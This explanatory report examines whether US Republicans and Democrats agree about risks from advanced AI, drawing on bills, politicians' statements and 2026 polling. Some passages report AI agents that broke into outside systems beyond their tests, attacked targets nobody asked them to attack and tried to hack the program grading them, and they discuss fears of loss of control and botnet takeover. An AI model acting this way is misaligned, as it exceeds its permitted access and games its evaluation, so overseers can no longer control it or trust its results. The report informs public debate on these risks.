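# Bipartisan concern about advanced AI in the United States, and the nonpartisan framing of AI-risk work

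## What would it mean for the parties to agree about AI risk?

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. The best-known US developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Republican and Democratic politicians have warned that these systems could do harm on a very large scale, and advocates of regulation often call this concern bipartisan. It is a recent political issue. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that AI policy was "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election and predicts that it will be the most important issue of 2028. By September 2026, the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives were telling reporters how they would keep AI from running out of control. Whether the parties agree depends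 on which risk is meant and how much agreement is required.

### The kinds of risk

Five dangers come up again and again in American speeches and bills.

Misuse is the danger that somebody will turn AI into a weapon or use it to make one. McGuire writes that current models find holes in secure software better than the best human specialists, and that they can guide a person with no training in biology through engineering a dangerous virus. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, which could happen without anyone intending harm. Those who fear it most are usually thinking of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Misuse and loss of control make up most of what specialists call catastrophic risk.

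The other three risks, concentration of power, job loss and harm to children, are more familiar. Concentration of power means that the few people who own the systems, or a government that uses them to watch its citizens, gain power over everyone else. Harm to children mostly means chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversation or encourage them to hurt themselves.

Politicians rarely separate these concerns. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, raises nearly all of them in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He asks about the billionaires who control the technology, the nearly 100 million American jobs he thinks it could replace within a decade, privacy, teenagers who turn to chatbots for company, the electricity and water that data centers use, and robot soldiers. After these, he asks whether humans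 could lose control of the planet. The subheading of another of his articles, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, reads: "It kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race."

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, weighs these concerns differently. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference that AI would make the most powerful people in the country "more powerful than ever", as UnHerd (2025) reported. His office likewise contrasted a small elite with working Americans in *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). Nine months later, in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) discussed jobs, data centers and safety. By safety he meant the safety of children, and he wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI is "your child's bedroom".

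Speakers call almost every item on the list "unprecedented", but for different reasons. Sanders applies the word to the whole list. UnHerd used it for the power that Hawley feared a small elite would gain. OpenAI called a July 2026 break-in by its own AI agents "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). The most precise use is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches towards broad goals, can match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could get around human control. It ties the phrase "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" to self-modification.

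Loss of control is the AI risk with the least precedent, because no earlier machine could rewrite itself or deceive the people running it. Societies have already experienced automation, monopolies and products that hurt children, and they have at least some laws on each. Biological weapons also have a history, though AI might increase the number of people able to make them.

Others say the risk is new because AI is advancing so quickly and could become so powerful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He had already warned in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But a sceptic can cite the same lack of precedent as a reason to call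 the risk speculative, since it has no track record.

A Republican and a Democrat who both say they fear "the risks of AI" may not fear any of the same risks, because two bills can use similar words and cover different things. For Hawley and Blumenthal, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system operates beyond the scope its designers intended, and their list of adverse incidents includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets alongside weapons and sabotage. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, chose a much narrower definition. Their draft of July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property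 damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that the public could not otherwise get, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition excludes job losses, loneliness among teenagers and the excessive power of billionaires.

### Four claims inside one word

Suppose they do mean the same risk. "Bipartisan agreement" can still stand for any of four claims:

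1. The risk is real.
2. It is a priority, ahead of other things that voters and legislators care about.
3. Government should act on it and not leave it to the companies.
4. This particular measure, a given bill or ban or testing scheme, is the right one.

Each kind of agreement needs its own evidence. Surveys about whether AI worries people bear on whether they think the risk is real, and the party gap, the difference in percentage points between Republicans' and Democrats' answers, shows how far the two groups agree on that. These surveys provide little evidence of how much priority people give the issue. McGuire reports that only 10 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI, but also that AI was missing from Gallup's latest tracking poll of the issues that matter most to voters. Political scientists use "salience" for the weight an issue has when people choose between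 candidates, and an issue can cause widespread concern but have very little salience. Approval of "regulation" in a poll suggests that respondents want government to act, though they may have no bill in mind. Evidence of agreement on a particular measure comes from who sponsors it and who votes for it.

In mid-September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted safeguards so that "we don't have an out-of-control AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human ability in all areas), CBN News reported in *'Gambling with Our Lives'*. But he warned that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader,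 called for decisive action to slow AI development. In the Senate, Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced systems, while some Democrats preferred tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks.

All four named politicians accepted that there was a danger. They disagreed, both within and between the parties, about what to do and how fast. On urgency, Luna was closer to Jeffries than to Johnson, the Speaker from her own party. Johnson had noticed the same pattern among the companies. He said their leaders all told him that guardrails were necessary but had "very different ideas about what that looks like".

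The parties can also support the same measure without sharing a view of the larger danger. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. Hawley takes the vote as a sign of "where the country stands". That may be true of chatbots and children, but the vote is no evidence of agreement about loss of control, because a senator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction could still have voted for the bill.

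### Bipartisan and nonpartisan

A bipartisan measure has supporters in both the Republican and Democratic parties, while a nonpartisan organisation has ties to neither. Journalists and campaigners often use the two words interchangeably, but a bill can be bipartisan with only two sponsors who speak for hardly anybody else in their parties, and a nonpartisan research group can work for years on a policy that only one party likes. A campaign committee that pays for advertisements for candidates of both parties is bipartisan in its spending but still heavily involved in electoral politics. Sanders is formally an independent, but in practice people in Washington count him on the Democratic side.

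US tax law requires some organisations to be nonpartisan. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may do research, educate the public and take positions on policy, and a public charity may lobby for or against bills as long as lobbying remains a limited part of its work. Private foundations face a penalty tax that effectively rules out lobbying. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A social-welfare group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit to further its purpose, and it may also spend on elections if that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and it generally does not have to publish their names. A super PAC exists to influence elections. It may raise and spend unlimited sums and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but it may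 not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The same donor may lawfully fund all three. When a social-welfare group gives to a super PAC, the public filing may name the group but not its donors. The charity must therefore stay out of candidate elections whatever its founders think, but none of the three has to hold views halfway between the parties.

### How AI risk entered party politics in 2026

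The event that politicians cite most became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI identified the system as its own. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), two of OpenAI's advanced models had exploited security flaws on their own during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, also during security tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access.

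On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. They cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that their draft was dated 13 July, three days before the break-in became public. The incident gave them their best argument for a bill they had already drafted. In early August, the Trump administration followed with a voluntary security review of advanced models before release.

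On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10 percent within the next decade, but considers the risk from present models low. These are personal judgements, not measurements, but both men had an unusually close view of the work. Politicians responded at once. Sanders promised a bill to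 ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had already joined him in backing a ban, called the situation "an emergency", according to Common Dreams.

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in the July break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei granted that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the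 same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presented this as a personal fear and gave no calculation to support it.

He also explained why he had changed his mind. A pause made little sense in 2023, he wrote, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas current ones are worth studying closely. His plan has three steps:

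- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have, which Anthropic committed itself to doing at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

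None of this, he insisted, means a halt to training.

Within hours, two of Amodei's rivals agreed with him. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to adopt the embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back while research continues at the same pace is much less than Amodei had asked for.

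Some critics accepted the case for restraint but distrusted the man making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should police itself when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is about who should act, not whether the risk is real, so it is a reason to look to government.

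Congress returned from recess on 14 September, two days after the essay. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators. President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax" the same day, while the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. The House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign for the 3 November midterms, and The Straits Times found no AI bill close to becoming law by then.

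## Do Republican and Democratic voters worry about AI equally?

Most Republicans and most Democrats want the government to do more about AI. By the autumn of 2026, however, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than twenty, depending on the question. Unease about AI, fear of a catastrophe and support for regulation are separate opinions.

Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. For a probability panel, they choose people at random, often from lists of home addresses, and invite them to join. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up online to take surveys. Pollsters weight the answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, but volunteers may differ from other people in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

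### General unease

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation with no position on AI policy, has asked Americans each year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. It surveyed 3,488 members of its probability panel between 22 and 28 June 2026 and found that 56 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49 percent of Republicans (Pew Research Center, *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*, 2026). Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, at 75 percent compared with 68 percent. A year earlier, Pew had surveyed 5,023 adults and found the parties level, at 51 and 50 percent (Pew Research Center, 2025), so claims that the parties are equally concerned rely on an old figure.

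The gap between the parties is larger on questions about the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. When YouGov (2026) asked nearly the same question for The Economist in May, the figures were 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. The Democratic figure therefore barely changed, while the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September. Part of that drop may be because different firms ran the two polls, but President Trump had also called the fears a hoax ten days before the AP-NORC interviews began.

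The size of the gap also depends on whether pollsters count any worry or only strong worry. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84.2 percent of Republicans, 85.2 percent of Democrats and 86.8 percent of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Its researchers called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". In an Economist poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but 29 percent of Republicans said that the risks were "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

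These results are compatible. The Wisconsin total includes both mild and severe worry, so a Republican who thinks AI is somewhat risky counts the same as a Democrat who thinks it is very risky. YouGov's figure includes only severe worry. Nearly everyone in both parties sees some risk, but Democrats are much more likely to see a severe one.

Republicans and Democrats disagree on whether AI is good or bad for society. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a probability panel between 9 and 13 October 2026, and The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Sixty-three percent of Democrats called AI bad for society, compared with 47 percent of Republicans, while 51 percent of Republicans called it good.

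### Fear of catastrophe

In the same October poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans. The 16-point gap between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only a few hundred respondents in each. Fear of misuse was more common and more widely shared across parties. Seventy-three percent of adults, including majorities in every partisan group, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. The largest partisan gap was over growing economic inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans considered a high risk.

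An earlier nationally representative poll, run by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025, found higher numbers and a smaller gap. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. The two polls measured different beliefs. AI could threaten humanity's future without killing everyone, and the October poll counted only respondents who rated the risk of extinction as high, so its lower numbers don't show that fear of extinction halved in eighteen months. Democrats were more fearful than Republicans in both polls.

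The partisan gap nearly disappears when pollsters ask about keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this, and Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Human control and protecting workers were among the priorities on which the parties agreed most. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) says that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment.

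This is strong evidence that Republican and Democratic voters both want AI kept under control, but weaker evidence that both fear a disaster, since people can want that control even if they think a disaster is unlikely.

The best-known poll on superhuman AI is little help in comparing the parties, because the reported figures cover US adults as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published it in October 2025 together with a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Majorities considered extinction and loss of control "very good" reasons not to build it. These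 results suggest that the fear is widespread, but Republicans and Democrats could still differ widely or not at all.

### Support for regulation

Majorities in both parties say the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans held this view. Views in both parties had hardly changed after a summer of rogue agents and resignations, as 80 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said in the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll that the federal government was not doing enough.

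Georgia's voters had similar views just before the midterms. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), 82 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. The University of Georgia conducted the poll by telephone with 1,000 likely voters between 7 and 15 October.

Eichen and colleagues also asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said yes, and the researchers concluded that the parties are "of one mind". They support this with a statistical test in which party made no significant difference after they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so comparing people of the same ideology removes much of what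 separates the parties. The test suggests that party loyalty itself made little difference in April 2025, even though support for strict regulation was 12 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

One academic survey did find the parties equally keen on regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation questioned 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Its method is unusual. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal, judged arguments for and against it, and only then gave their opinion, and experts from both sides checked the material beforehand. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these results:

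- 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats would make AI programs that take life-changing decisions, in fields such as hiring or health care, pass a government test before use.
- 82 and 78 percent would let the government audit such programs and require companies to fix the problems it finds.
- 77 and 76 percent would make companies tell the government, on request, how they trained them.
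- 83 and 78 percent would ban deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people or events) from campaign advertisements.
- 75 and 77 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that fire on targets without human control.

Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support most of these proposals, whereas Annenberg and ABC found partisan gaps of 24 and 26 points. The most likely explanation is that the polls asked different kinds of questions. People asked whether the government has done too little are judging those in charge, and in 2026 the president was a Republican. A Republican who favours testing AI may still hesitate to criticise Trump, while a Democrat may be glad to. People asked whether companies should have to pass a test don't have to judge Trump.

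Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than he had on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. Annenberg notes that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still a very large gap for a subject on which majorities of both parties want more regulation, and it appeared when the question named two politicians.

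Timing may also matter, since the Maryland survey took place in the summer of 2025, when Pew found no partisan gap in general concern either. The Maryland survey also covered mostly ordinary uses of AI, and only the weapons treaty came close to catastrophic risk.

Democrats are keener than Republicans on regulating AI, but they are now less confident that the government can do it effectively. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports this change in confidence.

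### A worked example

Majorities of both parties can support AI oversight without supporting it equally, as one question from a June 2026 poll shows. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that argues for public oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June. The question offered a choice between "light-touch oversight", under which companies would mostly test their own models and the government would step in after problems occurred, and a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Its introduction compared the review to the one that new drugs go through. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans chose the review. A USA Today story, carried by the Miami Herald as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, described this as bipartisan support for tighter regulation.

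Suppose that 350 people from each party answered, which is close to the true numbers. If a share *p* of *n* people choose an answer, the standard error of that share, roughly the distance by which chance typically moves it from the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To get the standard error of a difference between two separate groups, square the two errors, add them and take the square root:

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 350 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 350) ≈ 0.034

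The standard error of the gap is 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points. The 12-point gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points, a range well above zero.

The same numbers show clear majorities for review in both parties, despite the gap between them. The margin of error on the Republican share alone is about 5 points, so true Republican support is probably between 59 and 69 percent, and Democratic support is higher. Belief in a high risk of extinction also differs by party, but it is not a majority view in either.

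This calculation slightly overstates the poll's precision. A random sample of 1,007 people would have an overall margin of about 3.1 points, but AIPI reports 4.2, presumably because weighting makes a sample less precise. If the margin on the gap grows in the same proportion, it becomes about 9 points, and the plausible range runs from 3 to 21, which still excludes zero. No formula can measure the error that comes from using volunteers.

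AIPI asked a very similar question in the same poll. It told respondents that White House officials were considering an executive order creating a formal safety review for advanced models, gave an argument for each side, and asked whether they supported such a review. This time 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats said yes, a difference far smaller than its margin of error.

Republican support was almost the same in both questions, while Democratic support fell by 12 points. Democrats may have liked the idea less when it came from Trump's White House, or the objections about red tape and government control may have put them off. The two questions differ in too many ways to tell. A campaigner could accurately quote one result as evidence of consensus or the other as evidence of a divide.

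### Differences inside the parties

Republicans' views on AI vary with their attachment to Trump. In the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, about six in ten Republicans identified with MAGA, the president's "Make America Great Again" movement, and 80 percent of them approved of his handling of AI. Other Republicans split almost evenly, with 49 percent approving and 50 percent disapproving. These answers partly reflect loyalty to Trump, but on the more concrete question of building more data centers around the country, 53 percent of MAGA Republicans were in favor, compared with 30 percent of all adults.

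Most Trump voters want the government to play some role in AI. The POLITICO Poll (2026) reported in May that only 13 percent of those who voted for him in 2024 would leave AI to the market. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow, which are quite different policies.

Pew found that 63 percent of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 56 percent of all Democrats. Conservative Republicans had become less concerned since 2023, while the more moderate members of both parties had barely changed. The gap between the parties in 2026 therefore comes mainly from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

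Polls conflict on whether older or younger Americans worry more about AI. AIPI's June survey found that concern rises with age, from 41 percent among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 percent among those over 65. Most other pollsters have found the reverse. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park 2026) reports that young adults' concern is rising. The ABC poll found that 65 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC found more worry among people under 30 than among people over 60.

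The probability panels agree with one another, which makes their results more credible. Young people who volunteer for web surveys may also be unusually comfortable with technology, and AIPI's youngest group was small. The question itself may contribute, because people with mixed feelings could answer either way when asked to weigh excitement against concern. In May, YouGov found young adults more likely than older adults both to expect economic gains for everyone and to fear losing jobs they depend on. None of these comparisons separates young Republicans from young Democrats. Since young adults lean Democratic, party may explain some of the difference by age.

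Education and religion are harder to judge. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a 2025 poll in which 45 percent of college graduates and 25 percent of people who had not finished high school were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. But that is only one risk, and the comparison doesn't account for party. Transformer takes the signature of Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump adviser, on the superintelligence statement as evidence that the religious right is worried, but only a poll of churchgoers would show whether they agree with him.

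### Sponsors and wording

The most striking claims of consensus come from groups that want regulation. In *New Polling* (2026), the AI Policy Institute says it educates people about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, promotes legislation on the subject. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.

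A sponsor with a goal can still run an honest survey. AIPI publishes the full wording of its questions and includes the opposing case in most of them. AIPI also says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got closely matching answers. But its summary of the results understates the partisan gaps. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible" and says that the widest gap in the survey was 11 points, on restricting exports of AI technology to adversaries. Its tables show 12-point gaps on drug-style review and on whether government should focus on reviewing safety or on helping companies move quickly. When the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation at all, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. AIPI's chart of party gaps leaves out all three questions.

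AIPI's highest figures come from statements presented without an opposing argument. Eighty-six percent of respondents agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Eighty-four percent agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed, but someone who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to be careful had no way to say so. Many people also tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement an interviewer puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The party gap on such questions is small partly because agreement is so high in both parties that there is little room for one. For example, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans want an off switch.

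Support was lower when AIPI included objections. Fifty-nine percent favoured government testing of models for national security risks after reading that it might give officials too much influence and slow American companies down. This was 27 points below support for the off switch.

The alternatives a poll offers matter just as much. AIPI found that voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 to 21. Reporting that nearly two-thirds of Americans support a ban would be technically accurate, but most of them want one only if the alternative is no regulation. In AIPI's polls of January and February 2026 in closely contested House districts and Senate states, 81 percent preferred "guardrails", but the only alternative was a policy with no rules for AI developers, which few people in either party would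 defend.

Wording can also change which party is more enthusiastic. In AIPI's June poll, Republicans were ahead of Democrats in support for export controls, by 72 to 61 percent, and for national security testing, by 65 to 56. Democrats were ahead when the question set regulation against company freedom. In an older AIPI poll, which TIME reported in 2024, 75 percent of each party favoured "a careful controlled approach", presented as a way of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a purpose that appeals to Republicans. The right-leaning America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. But a foreign threat can also be presented as a reason to develop AI quickly, and the group warned that mentioning China's chance of taking the lead softens support for restrictions.

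The table shows what remains if one sets aside groups that campaign on AI and keeps only universities, news organisations and Pew.

| Question | Source and date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 54% | 76% | +22 |
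| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 53% | 60% | +7 |
| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 24% | 40% | +16 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 53% | 77% | +24 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 54% | 80% | +26 |
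| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 54% | 66% | +12 |
| Government test for AI that makes important decisions | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 84% | 81% | −3 |

Majorities in both parties support regulating AI. National surveys from four sponsors found this using different questions, and so did a survey of Georgia voters. In the Maryland survey, nearly eight in ten respondents backed the tests and audits after considering both sides, even though between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating decision-making programs convincing.

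Republican and Democratic voters differ little on some specific measures and on the goal of keeping AI under human control. They differ more on how serious the danger is, how likely extinction is, and whether the government is doing enough. On that last question, the Republican majority is only 53 or 54 percent, and the margin of error among Republicans is 4 or 5 points, so they could be evenly split. However, two separate polls had the same result, which makes it more believable.

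### How much AI matters to voters

Worry about AI played almost no part in how people chose their candidates in November 2026. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek panel that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In exit polls by CBS News (2026), voters overall ranked the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, while Republican voters put immigration second.

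Voters can rank AI low on such a list and still care about it. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Voters would welcome action on AI, though few would change their vote over it.

In local votes on 3 November, however, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 measures on data centers and similar developments, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement. A ballot measure covers a single issue, so a voter can oppose a data center without giving up a preferred candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found large majorities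 opposed to having a data center built in their own community.

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the Newsweek panel, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. But a town's result does not show how its Republicans voted, and statewide and national polls have found a partisan gap. In the October ABC poll, 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked about additional data centers in general and found that 79 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans opposed them.

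Opposition to data centers is a poor measure of fear about advanced AI. Opponents in Georgia mostly mentioned the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity. People can hold these objections without having any view on superintelligence, and those who fear it may not mind where data centers are built.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Republicans had a small edge on handling AI in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 23 to 21 percent in an AP-NORC poll, with 39 percent trusting neither party. By mid-October, Democrats led by 26 to 19 percent in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, and 49 percent trusted neither.

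## How do leaders on the right speak about AI risk?

Republican leaders publicly disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and who should restrain it. On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". The next day, Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering in Washington of people alarmed by AI. Hindustan Times reported that he and Bernie Sanders, who also attended, called for urgent laws to slow the technology down. Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, said the same day that AI companies "building Frankenstein" should stop.

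### Conservatives who want restraint

Populists on the right fear that AI will give more power to the people who own it. At the assembly, Bannon, like Sanders, warned about the unchecked power of technology "oligarchs". Josh Hawley had contrasted a small elite with working Americans in his conference speech a year earlier. Both concerns apply even if AI stays under human control, since a company whose models obeyed every order would be even more powerful.

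Both men have nevertheless backed measures aimed at the models themselves. Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal would force developers to submit their models to the government for testing, and Hindustan Times calls it the toughest of the federal proposals. Bannon and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement, quoted in Transformer, demands a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The public-support condition suits populists because it would give ordinary people a veto over a decision that a handful of executives now make.

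Religious conservatives ask whether people should build a mind greater than their own. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, raised theological questions about AI in an open letter to Trump. They welcomed AI tools that would help cure diseases, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people and beyond anyone's control. Moore signed the superintelligence statement five months later. Their position allows for rapid progress in useful AI, so they can hold it without opposing the industry or the President.

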